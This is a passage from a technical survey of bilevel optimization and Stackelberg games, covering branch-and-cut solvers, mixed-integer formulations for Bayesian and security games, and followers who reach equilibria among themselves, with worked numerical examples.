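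Most authors avoid the problem by assuming that the linking variables, the leader's variables that appear in the follower's constraints, are whole numbers. Once these are fixed, φ(x) is a constant, and finding the values of the other variables that are best for the leader is an ordinary mixed-integer program. If the linking variables are also bounded, there are only finitely many such programs, and the best of their solutions is optimal. In the example, a leader who had to choose x in steps of 0.01 would choose 0.01 and reach −0.99. When the leader can choose any fraction, some algorithms look for a solution whose value is within a chosen ε of the best attainable value.

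### Branch and cut

The leading exact methods combine branching with cuts. They solve the high-point relaxation without its whole-number requirements, check whether the follower's choices in that solution are optimal given the leader's, and exclude the solution if they are not. Moore and Bard's example illustrates these steps.

The relaxation returns (2, 4), where the leader's objective value is −42. But at x = 2 the follower's best choice is y = 2, so (2, 4) is not valid. This gives the valid pair (2, 2), whose value of −22 is the best found so far.

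Next the method looks for a cut that removes (2, 4). At this point the follower could improve by lowering y by 1. Such a step is called an improving direction, and it rules out many points at once. Lowering y by 1 is feasible wherever 2x − y ≤ 14 and 2x + 10y ≥ 25, so no whole-number pair in this region is a best response. Since all the coefficients are whole numbers, we can move each boundary outwards by 1, and there will still be no valid pair strictly inside. The two edges of the relaxation that meet at (2, 4) leave the enlarged region at (8, 1) and at about (0.62, 2.28). The line through these two points gives the cut

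37x + 214y ≤ 510.

This is an intersection cut, a type of cut that Balas introduced for integer programming in 1971 and that Fischetti, Ljubić, Monaci and Sinnl adapted to bilevel problems. In this example, it removes all eight whole-number pairs that the follower would reject and keeps all eight that the follower would choose.

The relaxation now returns the point (0.62, 2.28), with a cost of about −23.4. The method branches on x:

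- With x ≤ 0, the cost is at least −15, which is worse than −22.
- With x ≥ 1, the relaxation gives y = 2.21 and a cost of about −23.1, so the method branches on y.
- With x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 2, the cost is at least −22.2. The leader's cost must be a whole number, so this branch has nothing better than −22.
- With x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 3, the cut leaves no feasible point.

This proves that (2, 2) is optimal.

An improving solution, here the follower's decision y = 2, can also give a cut. This decision is available for every x from 1 to 6, so the follower would never choose a larger y for those x, and the cut is y ≤ 2. It removes only four of the eight invalid pairs, leaving, for example, (6, 2). But it removes the fractional point (1, 2.2), which the first cut keeps, so neither kind of cut is always stronger.

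Tahernejad and Ralphs (2025), in *Valid Inequalities for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems*, prove that the smallest convex set containing every valid pair is a polyhedron if the data are rational, the relaxation is bounded and the linking variables are whole numbers. In principle, cuts alone could therefore reduce the game to a linear program over this polyhedron, but finding all of the polyhedron's sides is as hard as solving the original problem.

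Lozano and Smith proposed another approach in 2017, which builds the value function from individual follower decisions. For each decision the follower might take, the leader must either make it infeasible or accept a response at least as good for the follower. In the example, the decision y = 1 gives the condition "x ≤ 2 or y ≤ 1", and y = 2 gives "x ≥ 7 or y ≤ 2". (The case x ≤ 0 is already infeasible.) These two conditions describe the follower's behavior exactly. Larger problems can need exponentially many conditions, so algorithms add each one only when a candidate solution violates it. Each either-or condition also needs binary variables and big-M constants.

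Lagos and Matsypura extend this approach to a leader who must decide before knowing which of several scenarios the follower will face. They give each scenario its own copy of the leader's decision, penalize differences between the copies, and adjust the penalties until the copies agree. Their algorithm solved small and medium-sized problems to optimality. On the largest ones it produced tight bounds, while the method they compared it with produced none.

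### The solver MibS

MibS is an open-source branch-and-cut solver for bilevel problems with linear objectives and constraints and some whole-number variables. Version 1.1 looked for bilevel cuts only when the relaxation returned whole numbers, where a cut is almost certain to exist. Tahernejad and Ralphs realised that this severely limited the number of cuts, so version 1.2 can also look for them at fractional points.

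Many of these attempts fail. At (1, 2.2) in the example, lowering y by 1 would give 1.2, but the follower needs at least 1.3. When the solver looked for an improving direction at every opportunity, between 38% and 65% of attempts failed, depending on the set of test problems. Restricting the search to whole-number points reduced the failure rate to 3% or less, but searching at every opportunity was usually faster overall because it produced more cuts.

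It also changed which branching rule works best. Branching on linking variables first had seemed sensible, because the problem becomes an ordinary integer program once they are fixed. Tahernejad and Ralphs compared this rule with branching on any fractional variable. For problems with only whole-number variables, excluding interdiction problems, the averages were:

| Branching rule | Nodes in the search tree | Calls to solve the follower's problem | Seconds | Cuts per node |
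|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fractional variable | 2,226 | 8 | 52 | 0.23 |
| Linking variables first | 24,498 | 1,400 | 175 | 0.07 |

In interdiction problems, the leader removes items or routes that the follower could use, and the players' objectives are exact opposites. For these problems, branching on linking variables first is still clearly better, and so is using a specialised cut. Suppose that the follower's best plan uses two items worth 6 and 4, and that xi = 1 if the leader removes item i. If the rest of a plan stays feasible after a removal, the follower can earn at least 10 − 6x1 − 4x2, which gives the solver a lower bound on the follower's total for every decision the leader could make.

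On most other problems, cuts from improving directions gave the shortest running times. Most other kinds of cut made the search tree smaller but took so long to generate that they saved little or no time. Cuts from improving directions, however, did poorly on one set of problems whose constraints had coefficients of both signs, and cuts from improving solutions made more progress on problems that remained unsolved after an hour.

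Overall, MibS 1.2 was much faster than version 1.1 and roughly as fast as the solver by Fischetti and colleagues. That solver, which is built on the commercial solver CPLEX, had found proven optima for 822 of 874 test problems in 2017. Such results depend heavily on the choice of problems, and researchers now have a shared collection, the Bilevel Optimization Instance Library (BOBILib). It appeared after Tahernejad and Ralphs had finished most of their experiments, but it includes the problems they used.

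### One test for two tasks

Branch-and-cut solvers usually solve one integer program to check whether the follower's response is optimal and another to find a cut. Battista and Ralphs (2026), in *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization*, use a single program for both. Given a point (x, y), it searches for a whole-number change w that lowers the follower's cost and keeps y + w feasible. Any such w provides a cut. If the point is in whole numbers and no such w exists, y is a best response. The solver therefore never needs to compute φ(x).

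Combining the two tasks barely changed running times by itself, and the benefit came from a quicker way of finding w. Battista and Ralphs first try only small changes, such as one variable by 2 or two variables by 1 each. If none of these works and the point is in whole numbers, the solver must still run the exact program, because otherwise it might accept a point that the follower would reject.

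The best version used the exact program near the top of the search tree and the quick search from depth 10 onwards. Excluding interdiction problems, it was at least 20% faster than the comparable version of MibS on about 75% of the problems, and at least 50% faster on more than half. With the quick search added, MibS solved more than 50 problems that its default settings had not solved within an hour. But the default settings were still clearly the fastest on interdiction problems, because they include the specialised cuts.

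### General-purpose and specialised solvers

A method designed for one kind of problem can gain much more than a general one. *An Exact Algorithm for the Max–Min Covering Location Blocker Problem* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who wants to block the cheapest set of locations that keeps the follower's service below a target. The follower opens facilities at the remaining locations within a budget. Each customer's service is measured by the worst open facility that could serve them. One application is public defibrillators, since a bystander may not find the best one nearby.

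Their algorithm uses inequalities like the one for the two items. If a follower's plan provides a total service level of 10 and the target is 7, the leader must block enough of the plan's locations to remove at least 3. Counting each blocked location as removing up to 10 gives a simple but weak inequality. Zhang and colleagues get a stronger one by calculating a smaller limit for each location. They cannot use the standard formulas for these limits, because closing a facility can sometimes improve a customer's guaranteed service.

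The algorithm was 10 to 1,000 times faster than two general-purpose bilevel solvers, and it solved problems that neither could finish. With a moderate number of candidate locations, it handled 300,000 customers within an hour. The number of locations is the main limit. Zhang and colleagues compared the solvers only on the problem they designed the algorithm for, but the comparison agrees with the results on interdiction, where specialised cuts also beat general ones.

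### Followers with continuous but nonconvex problems

The follower's problem may be nonconvex even when the follower can choose fractions, as in Mirrlees's example, where the KKT conditions hold at points the follower would not choose. Mitsos, Lemonidis and Barton published a global method for such problems in 2008, and Mitsos extended it to whole-number variables in 2010. The method estimates the value function from follower decisions it has already found.

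For example, a leader chooses x between 0 and 1 to minimise (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², and the follower chooses y between 0 and 1 to maximise (y − x)². The follower picks y = 1 if x is below 0.5 and y = 0 if x is above it. The KKT conditions also allow y = x, which is the follower's worst choice. The KKT program therefore returns (x, y) = (1, 1), where the leader's objective is 0.

The global method also starts from (1, 1), because this is the solution of the high-point relaxation. It then solves the follower's problem globally at x = 1 and finds y = 0. The pair (1, 0) is valid and costs 1, so the optimal cost lies between 0 and 1. From now on, the follower must do at least as well as it would with y = 0:

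(y − x)² ≥ x².

This means y is either 0 or at least 2x. With this constraint added, the leader's best point is (0.5, 1), where the leader's objective value is 0.25. Solving the follower's problem at x = 0.5 confirms that y = 1 is a best response, so the lower and upper bounds are both 0.25 and the method stops.

In this example, y = 0 is always feasible for the follower. If the leader's choice could make it infeasible, the new constraint would apply only where y = 0 remained feasible, as in Lozano and Smith's either-or conditions. Every step also requires solving a nonconvex problem to global optimality, and in general such methods can guarantee only a solution within a chosen tolerance.

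Kleniati and Adjiman's branch-and-sandwich method divides the variables' ranges into smaller pieces and tightens lower and upper bounds on both the value function and the leader's objective. It terminates in finite time if all the variables are bounded and the functions are smooth enough. Kleinert and colleagues report that tests of the method in 2015 used mixed-integer problems with at most 12 variables and 7 constraints. These problems are far smaller than the linear ones that branch-and-cut solvers handle.

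### Followers who are only nearly optimal

A follower who faces a hard integer program may not solve it exactly. Shi, Prokopyev and Ralphs therefore studied followers who check only small changes to their decision. A decision is k-optimal if the follower cannot improve it by any feasible change of total size k or less. With k = 0, every feasible decision qualifies, which gives the high-point relaxation. As k grows, fewer decisions qualify, until only the best responses remain.

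For an optimistic leader, each value of k gives a lower bound on the true optimal cost, and the bound never gets worse as k increases. Shi and colleagues defined these bounds for followers with yes-or-no decisions and found that k of about 3 was a good compromise between bound quality and computing time. Battista and Ralphs extended the definition to followers with any whole-number variables, or a mix of whole-number and continuous ones. They also proved that cuts from improving directions of size at most k, together with the whole-number requirements, give exactly these bounds.

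For any fixed k ≥ 1, deciding whether a solution of a given quality exists is NP-complete, so the problem no longer has the extra difficulty of a Σ2p problem. With n whole-number variables, there are only about n^k changes to check, and each check is quick.

In Moore and Bard's example, k = 1 is exact because the follower can always reach the smallest y in steps of 1. With several variables, small steps may not be enough. Battista and Ralphs give an example with two follower variables in which the follower can improve one decision only by raising one variable by 4 and lowering the other by 1. These changes total 5, so a follower with k = 4 would not find the improvement.

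We can also let the follower make any decision whose cost is within a fixed amount δ of the optimum, replacing f(x, y) ≤ φ(x) with f(x, y) ≤ φ(x) + δ. In 2025, Xie, Ralphs and Prokopyev developed a branch-and-cut method for this kind of follower. The two definitions can give different results. In Moore and Bard's example, a follower with δ = 1 may choose y = 3 when x = 2, which lowers an optimistic leader's cost from −22 to −32, while a follower with k = 1 would continue down to y = 2.

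Under either definition, an optimistic leader assumes that the follower will choose whichever nearly optimal response is best for the leader, which is a risky prediction if the follower is imperfect. A cautious leader would plan for the worst of these responses. In this example the leader would still get −22, because the follower's best decision is also the worst one for the leader. If the players' interests are less directly opposed, a small mistake by the follower can worsen the leader's objective value far more than the follower's.

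## How is the best mixed commitment computed in a finite game?

In many Stackelberg games, each player chooses from a short list of actions, such as which terminal to guard or which to attack. The follower's decision is then discrete, as in Moore and Bard's example, but computing the leader's best commitment takes only polynomial time if the leader knows the follower's payoffs. The computation becomes hard when the leader is unsure which kind of follower will appear.

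The leader in such a game can also commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. The follower sees the probabilities but not the action that the leader draws. For example, a burglar who watches a street for weeks learns how often the patrol passes each house, but not where it will be tonight.

### A game with two actions each

In the following game, the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and each player wants a high payoff for themselves.

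| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the players move at the same time, the leader plays Up because it pays more than Down in either column. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to Down instead, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 3.

The leader does better still by mixing. If the leader plays Up with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so Right is a best response as long as p is at most 1/2. Against Right, the leader earns 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which reaches 3.5 at p = 1/2.

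At the equal mix the follower is indifferent, and if the follower chose Left, the leader would earn only 1.5. The leader can avoid this risk with little loss of payoff by setting p = 0.49. The follower then strictly prefers Right, and the leader earns 3.49.

*Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) uses almost the same game, but the follower gets 2 instead of 1 from Down-Right. The follower then strictly prefers Right at the equal mix, so the leader can raise p to 2/3 and earn about 3.67.

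### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

Suppose the leader has m actions and the follower has n. Write Rij for the leader's payoff and Cij for the follower's when the leader plays i and the follower plays j. With x and y as the players' probabilities, the bilevel program is:

maximise Σi Σj Rij xi yj over x and y, subject to

x1 + … + xm = 1, x ≥ 0, and

y maximises Σi Σj Cij xi yj among all y ≥ 0 with y1 + … + yn = 1.

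This is the optimistic version, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Game theorists call its solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader's payoff in this equilibrium is the Stackelberg value V, which is 3.5 in the example.

The follower never needs to mix. If a mixed response is optimal, so is every action in it, and at least one of those actions is as good for the leader as the mixture.

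Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2016) say in *Novel formulations for general and security Stackelberg games* that the leader can always get the desired response by moving slightly away from the equilibrium mix, as with p = 0.49. This works only if some mix makes that response strictly best for the follower. If two of the follower's actions always give the follower the same payoff but give the leader different payoffs, no change in x will break the tie.

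### One linear program for each response

Conitzer and Sandholm gave the standard method in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2006). Choose one follower action j and look for the best mixed strategy to which j is a best response:

maximise Σi Rij xi over x, subject to

Σi Cij xi ≥ Σi Cih xi for every other follower action h,

x1 + … + xm = 1 and x ≥ 0.

This is a linear program. Solving it for each of the n follower actions and keeping the best result gives V. If the program for an action has no feasible point, the follower would never choose that action, so the method skips it.

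In the example, the program for Left maximises 1 + p subject to p ≥ 1/2 and returns 2 at p = 1. The program for Right maximises 3 + p subject to p ≤ 1/2 and returns 3.5.

The leader's problem is not convex. As p increases from 0 to 1, the leader's payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, drops to 1.5 just after p = 1/2, and then rises to 2. But the payoff is linear on each piece, and there are only as many pieces as the follower has actions. This follower makes a single choice from a list, whereas the follower in the proof based on 3-SAT made many separate either-or choices. The leader affects the follower's payoff from each action but not which actions are available. The KKT form has n complementarity pairs and so up to 2^n cases, but only the n cases in which a single yj is positive need to be checked.

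Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show that the n programs merge into one. Its variables zij are the probabilities of each pair of actions:

maximise Σi Σj Rij zij over z, subject to

Σi (Cij − Cih) zij ≥ 0 for every j and h,

all zij ≥ 0, and the zij sum to 1.

The numbers in column j, divided by their total, form a mixed strategy to which j is a best response. The objective is therefore a weighted average of payoffs achievable in the n separate programs, so it cannot exceed the highest of those payoffs. In the example, the solution puts 1/2 on Up-Right and 1/2 on Down-Right, which again gives 3.5.

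If the leader draws a pair (i, j) from z, plays i and recommends j to the follower, the merged program's constraints ensure that the follower wants to comply. A correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game also requires that the leader want to comply. The merged program omits this requirement, so V is at least as high as the leader's payoff in any correlated equilibrium, as von Stengel and Zamir first proved.

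A leader might also promise payments that depend on the outcome. In the example, a leader who committed to Up and paid the follower 1 for choosing Right would keep 3, which is less than the leader earns by mixing without payments. Payments can help in other games. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) shows that some versions of the problem with payments have polynomial-time algorithms, while others are NP-hard.

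### Followers of unknown type

In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the follower has one of K types, each with its own payoffs. The leader knows the probability of each type but must commit to a single x before learning the follower's type.

Suppose the leader in the example may face either the original follower or the one from Paruchuri and colleagues' version. The first type plays Right if p is at most 1/2, and the second type plays Right if p is at most 2/3. At p = 1/2 both play Right and the leader earns 3.5. At p = 2/3 the leader earns about 3.67 from the second type but only 1.67 from the first. Moving from p = 1/2 to p = 2/3 raises the leader's expected payoff only if the second type has a probability above 11/12.

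The Harsanyi transformation treats all the types as one follower, who chooses a complete plan with an action for each type, so the method of multiple linear programs still works. With two types and two actions there are four plans, and one of them (the first type plays Right and the second plays Left) is never a best response. In general, K types with n actions each give n^K plans, and each plan needs its own linear program. Fourteen types with two actions each require 16,384 programs.

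Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment against unknown types is NP-hard. One can see why from a puzzle about N people, some pairs of whom are enemies: are there k people with no enemies among them? This is the independent-set problem, which is NP-hard. To turn it into a game, give the leader one action per person and the follower one equally likely type per person. Type v can join or stay out, and staying out pays 0. Joining pays

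- k − 1 if the leader draws v,
- −(k + 1) if the leader draws an enemy of v, and
- −1 if the leader draws anyone else.

Together, these mean that type v is willing to join only if v's probability is at least 1/k plus the total probability of v's enemies. Two enemies can never both join, because each would need a higher probability than the other. If the leader earns 1 whenever the follower joins, the leader can earn at least k/N exactly when there are k people of whom no two are enemies. The leader does this by drawing each of those k people with probability 1/k.

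Settling for an approximate answer does not remove the problem. In *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) describe their results on computing nearly optimal commitments as mostly negative.

The problem is easier if either the number of types or the number of leader actions is fixed. With a fixed number of types, n^K is polynomial in n. With a fixed number of leader actions, most plans are impossible. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows this by counting the regions of x in which every type's response stays the same. For example, if the leader has two actions, x is a single number p. Fourteen types with two actions each have at most 14 switching points, which divide the range of p into at most 15 intervals. The leader needs one linear program per interval, so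 at most 15 instead of 2^14 = 16,384.

### The mixed-integer form

Paruchuri and colleagues avoid listing the plans by giving each type its own variables. They start from the follower's linear program for a fixed x. Its dual problem has a single variable a, which must be at least as large as the follower's payoff from every action. At the optimum a equals that payoff for the best action, so it is the follower's value function φ(x). Complementarity requires

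yj(a − Σi Cij xi) = 0 for every j.

Since the follower does not need to mix, each yj can be a binary variable. Now let πk be the probability of type k, and add an index k to the payoffs and to the follower's variables. The leader's program is:

maximise Σk πk Σi Σj Rijk xi yjk, subject to

0 ≤ ak − Σi Cijk xi ≤ M(1 − yjk) for every j and k,

y1k + … + ynk = 1 and yjk ∈ {0, 1} for every k,

x1 + … + xm = 1 and x ≥ 0.

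If yjk = 1, the first line makes j a best response for type k. For actions that type k does not choose, the big-M constant relaxes the upper limit. The program has the same optimal value as the one with n^K plans, because a plan is optimal for the combined follower exactly when each part is optimal for its type.

The objective still multiplies x by y. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore replace each product xi yjk with a new variable zijk. The constraints

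Σi zijk = yjk, Σj zijk = xi and zijk ≥ 0

make this exact. If type k does not choose j, all the zijk for that j are zero, and if type k does choose j, each zijk equals xi. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which its inventors named DOBSS.

Valid big-M constants are easy to find here, unlike in general linear bilevel programs. Casorrán and colleagues show that M for action j and type k can be the largest gap, over all rows, between the type's best payoff in the row and its payoff from j. In the two-by-two game, M is 1 for both columns.

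DOBSS has nK binary variables, which still allow n^K combinations, but branch and bound rarely examines them all. Paruchuri and colleagues tested it on a game between a patrol that visits two houses in some order and a robber who picks one house. With two houses and 14 robber types, solving the multiple linear programs took about 1,000 seconds, while DOBSS took less than 0.1 seconds. With four houses, the multiple linear programs could handle only five types within 30 minutes, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types within 400 seconds.

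They also computed the best equilibrium of the simultaneous game. With two or three houses, the patrol's payoff in this equilibrium was the same as under the best commitment, but with four houses it was almost 8% lower on average.

### Tighter formulations

Different mixed-integer programs for the same game can have very different relaxations. Casorrán, Fortz and colleagues (2019), in *A study of general and security Stackelberg game formulations*, rank them by how close the relaxation comes to the true optimum. The weakest, called D2, has no z variables and uses a second set of big-M constraints to limit the leader's payoff. DOBSS is at least as tight. The tightest, MIP-p-G, keeps the z variables but replaces the big-M constraints with Conitzer and Korzhyk's, one set for each type:

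Σi (Cijk − Cihk) zijk ≥ 0 for every j, h and k.

The difference appears in a small game where the payoffs, leader's first, are (0, 1) for Up-Left, (1, 0) for Up-Right, and (0, 0) for both outcomes in the Down row. The follower chooses Left whenever Up has any probability, so V is 0. The DOBSS relaxation allows the follower to be half on Left and half on Right, and pairs Up only with Right, which gives the leader 0.5. In MIP-p-G, the constraint for Right forces the probability of Up-Right to be zero, so the relaxation also gives 0. With a single type, the MIP-p-G relaxation always gives V, so the binary variables are unnecessary.

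In the 2016 preprint of the study, Casorrán and colleagues tested the programs on 270 random games with 10 to 30 actions per player and two to six types. On average, the relaxation exceeded the true optimum by 111% for D2, 32% for DOBSS and 8% for MIP-p-G. MIP-p-G's relaxation takes the longest to solve, but the program was clearly the fastest overall when a tenth of the payoffs could be up to ten times as large as the rest. When all payoffs came from the same range, it was about as fast as DOBSS.

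### Security games

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used ARMOR, a scheduling program built on DOBSS, since 2007. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using a program called IRIS in 2009, and the Coast Guard began using PROTECT in 2011. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) explain in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* that such programs are useful because attackers can exploit a predictable allocation of officers, dogs or checkpoints.

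In a security game, the leader has r guards for n targets, and the follower attacks one target. If every set of r targets is a separate leader action, ten guards and 100 targets give about 17 trillion actions. But both players' payoffs depend only on which target the follower attacks and whether a guard covers it. The leader can therefore choose a coverage probability cj for each target instead, subject to

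0 ≤ cj ≤ 1 for every j, and c1 + … + cn ≤ r.

If target j is covered with probability cj, an attack on it gives each player an expected payoff of cj times their payoff for a covered target plus (1 − cj) times their payoff for an uncovered one. These expressions replace the sums over x in the mixed-integer program.

This step loses no generality, because mixing real patrols can produce any allowed coverage vector. The corners of the set of allowed vectors are exactly the plans that cover at most r targets with certainty and leave the rest uncovered, and every other allowed vector is a weighted average of these corners. Casorrán and colleagues note that n + 1 different patrols are always enough.

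For example, suppose that three targets A, B and C are worth 6, 3 and 2 to the attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded, and that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If two guards always protect A and B, the attacker goes to C and the defender loses 2. The best coverage probabilities are 5/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/2 for C. Each target is then worth an expected 1 to the attacker, so randomising halves the defender's expected loss.

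A rule that McNaughton devised in 1959 for scheduling jobs on machines can turn these probabilities into patrols. The rule places the three probabilities end to end along a line of length 2 and cuts the line in the middle, so each guard gets a piece of length 1. The first guard's piece covers A up to 5/6 and then B, and the second guard's covers B up to 1/2 and then C. A single random number between 0 and 1 then gives a position on both pieces, and each guard goes to the target at that position. The guards protect A and B with probability 1/2, A and C with probability 1/3, and B and C with probability 1/6. They never go to the same target, because no coverage probability exceeds 1.

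ERASER, by Kiekintveld and colleagues, is the coverage version of D2. Casorrán and colleagues derived the coverage versions of the other two programs, SDOBSS and MIP-p-S, which also track the probability that a guard covers one target while the follower attacks another. The table shows each program's average gap over all their security experiments and the share of 300 difficult games (30 to 70 targets and 6 to 12 attacker types) it solved within 30 minutes.

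| Program | Variables and constraints grow with | Average gap of the relaxation | Difficult games solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER | nK | 205% | 45% |
| SDOBSS | n²K | 29% | 56% |
| MIP-p-S | n²K | 1.7% | 95% |

The smallest program, ERASER, was the fastest on about 80% of the easier games, which had 10 to 50 targets, two to eight types and payoffs drawn from a single range. All these games had random payoffs, so the ranking could change with payoffs from a real airport or port.

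### Guards who must follow schedules

Coverage probabilities are harder to use when a guard covers several targets at once. Suppose one air marshal can take either flights A and B or flights C and D. The marshal covers two flights a day, so the coverage probabilities add up to 2. Covering both A and C with certainty would also give a total of 2, but the marshal cannot do that. The program needs further constraints to exclude such combinations of probabilities, and in general there may be too many constraints to list.

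Kleinert and colleagues summarise 2010 results by Korzhyk, Conitzer and others on when this problem becomes hard, even with a single follower type. If all guards are interchangeable, it can be solved in polynomial time when each schedule covers at most two targets, but it is NP-hard when schedules can be longer. If each guard can cover only certain targets, it can be solved in polynomial time when each schedule covers one target, but it is NP-hard when schedules can cover two.

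In the road-network games that *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* studies, the defender places guards on roads and the attacker chooses a whole route, so the number of attacker actions also grows exponentially with the size of the network.

In 2010, Jain, Kardes and colleagues proposed a branch-and-price method for long schedules. It starts with a few patrols and adds another only when that patrol could improve the leader's payoff, so it can reach a proven optimum without listing every patrol.

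## What changes when several followers reach an equilibrium among themselves?

In many markets and networks, several followers respond to the leader at once, and each follower's best response depends on what the others do. The leader must then predict a Nash equilibrium among the followers, a set of decisions in which no follower can gain by changing only its own decision.

Suppose a third firm joins the duopoly as a second follower. With a − c = 12, the leader makes q1 units, and the two followers then choose q2 and q3 at the same time. Their best responses are q2 = (12 − q1 − q3)/2 and q3 = (12 − q1 − q2)/2. Both hold only if each follower makes (12 − q1)/3 units. The leader's profit is then q1(12 − q1)/3, which is greatest at q1 = 6. Each follower makes 2 units, and the leader earns 12.

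Treating the two followers as one optimiser would give a wrong answer. If they maximised their joint profit, they would make 3 units in total instead of 4, and the leader would earn 18. They make 4 units because each ignores the loss its output causes the other. The set S(x) therefore contains the equilibria among the followers, and the leader's program is a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints (MPEC).

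### Variational inequalities

A variational inequality can describe many kinds of equilibrium. Let C(x) be the convex set of joint decisions y that the followers can take, and let H(x, y) be a list of costs, one for each component of y. A solution is a y in C(x) for which

(v − y)·H(x, y) ≥ 0 for every v in C(x).

In other words, if the costs stayed at their current values, no allowed change in y would lower the total.

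To describe a Nash equilibrium this way, suppose each follower i chooses yi from a closed convex set to minimise a cost fi that is smooth and convex in yi. H then lists the derivative of each follower's cost with respect to that follower's own decision. If v differs from y only in follower i's part, the inequality means that no small change in yi lowers fi to first order, and because fi is convex in yi, no large change lowers it either. Conversely, at a Nash equilibrium this inequality holds for each follower separately, and adding these inequalities gives the variational inequality. *Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* (2016) takes this equivalence from a monograph by Facchinei and Pang.

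### A toll on one of two roads

In traffic models, a single driver usually has no effect on travel times. The drivers are the followers, and they reach a Wardrop equilibrium, in which none of them can lower their own cost by switching routes.

Suppose one unit of traffic can use two roads. The travel time on the first road equals its flow y1, and the second road always takes time 1. The leader is an agency that charges a toll x ≥ 0 on the first road, measured in the same units as time. The costs are H = (y1 + x, 1), and the flows are nonnegative and add up to 1. Any traffic that leaves one road joins the other, so the variational inequality becomes

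(v1 − y1)(y1 + x − 1) ≥ 0 for every v1 between 0 and 1.

Without a toll, the only solution is y1 = 1, so all drivers take the first road and the total travel time is 1. With a toll of 0.5, the solution is y1 = 0.5. Half of the drivers then take time 0.5 and the other half take time 1, so the total falls to 0.75.

To find the best toll, the agency can write the equilibrium as complementarity conditions:

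minimise y1² + y2 over x, y1, y2 and λ, subject to

x ≥ 0, y1 + y2 = 1,

0 ≤ y1 ⊥ y1 + x − λ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ y2 ⊥ 1 − λ ≥ 0.

Here λ is the lowest cost of any road, including the toll. Every road in use must cost exactly λ, and an unused road can't cost less. There are three cases:

- If drivers use both roads, both cost 1 and y1 = 1 − x. The total time is x² − x + 1, which is smallest at x = 0.5, where it is 0.75.
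- If they use only the first road, x must be 0 and the total is 1.
- If they use only the second road, x must be at least 1 and the total is again 1.

A toll of 0.5 is therefore globally optimal. It doesn't make the drivers better off, because each still bears a cost of 1, either as time alone or as time plus toll. The gain of 0.25 goes to the agency as revenue, which it could return to them.

The high-point relaxation, in which the agency assigns drivers to roads directly, also gives 0.75. But if the agency could toll only the second road, all drivers would stay on the first road and the total would remain 1.

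### When the followers act like a single optimiser

Wang explains that an MPEC becomes an ordinary bilevel program if H is the gradient in y of some function θ(x, y) that is convex in y. The variational inequality is then the optimality condition for minimising θ over C(x). Such a θ is a potential function. In the toll example,

θ = y1²/2 + xy1 + y2.

The drivers behave like a single follower who minimises θ, although θ is neither their total travel time nor any driver's own cost. The two follower firms also have a potential function,

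θ = q2² + q3² + q2q3 − (12 − q1)(q2 + q3).

Their joint cost would have 2q2q3 in place of q2q3, which is why maximising joint profit gives a different answer.

A potential function exists only if the followers affect each other symmetrically. Suppose a factory upstream pollutes the water that a factory downstream uses. The upstream factory minimises y1²/2 − y1, and the downstream factory minimises y2²/2 − y2 + 0.5y1y2. The upstream output changes the downstream factory's marginal cost, but not the other way round, so no potential function exists. The variational inequality still gives the equilibrium, y1 = 1 and y2 = 0.5. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) uses this approach to extend earlier results on potential games to networks with asymmetric influence.

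Even without a potential function, the leader can replace the equilibrium with the KKT conditions of all the followers together. In *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games*, Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) show that the resulting program has the same global solutions as the game if every follower's problem is convex and satisfies Slater's condition at every x. As with one follower, the program can have local solutions that are not local solutions of the game.

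### Existence and uniqueness of the followers' equilibrium

A variational inequality has a solution if C(x) is nonempty, convex and compact (closed and bounded) and H is continuous in y. For Nash equilibria, Debreu proved a similar theorem that requires each follower's cost to be continuous and convex in that follower's own decision. Without such conditions, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, two followers might each have to pick one of two roads, where the first wants to meet the second and the second wants to avoid the first. Whatever they pick, one of them would rather switch. If no equilibrium exists at some x, the leader's program excludes that x.

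The solution is unique if H is strictly monotone in y, which means that

(u − v)·(H(x, u) − H(x, v)) > 0 for any two different u and v in C(x).

If u and v were both solutions, then (v − u)·H(x, u) ≥ 0 and (u − v)·H(x, v) ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities shows that the expression above is at most zero, a contradiction.

H is strongly monotone if the expression is at least c‖u − v‖² for some fixed c > 0. If H is also continuous, there is exactly one solution, even if C(x) is unbounded. In the toll example, the expression equals (u1 − v1)², which is half of ‖u − v‖² because the flows add up to 1. So H is strongly monotone with c = 1/2, and the traffic equilibrium is unique for every toll.

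An equilibrium can exist but be hard to compute. Kapron and Samieefar (2024) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* that finding even an approximate solution of a general variational inequality is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest ones.

### Existence of a best decision for the leader

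The leader may have no best decision x even if the followers have a unique equilibrium for every x. Wang gives an example with a single follower, who minimises y subject to −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 and xy ≤ 0, for x between −1 and 1. The follower chooses y = 0 if x is negative and y = −1 otherwise. If the leader minimises x² − y, the objective equals x² when x is negative and x² + 1 otherwise, so the leader can bring it arbitrarily close to 0 but not to 0 itself.

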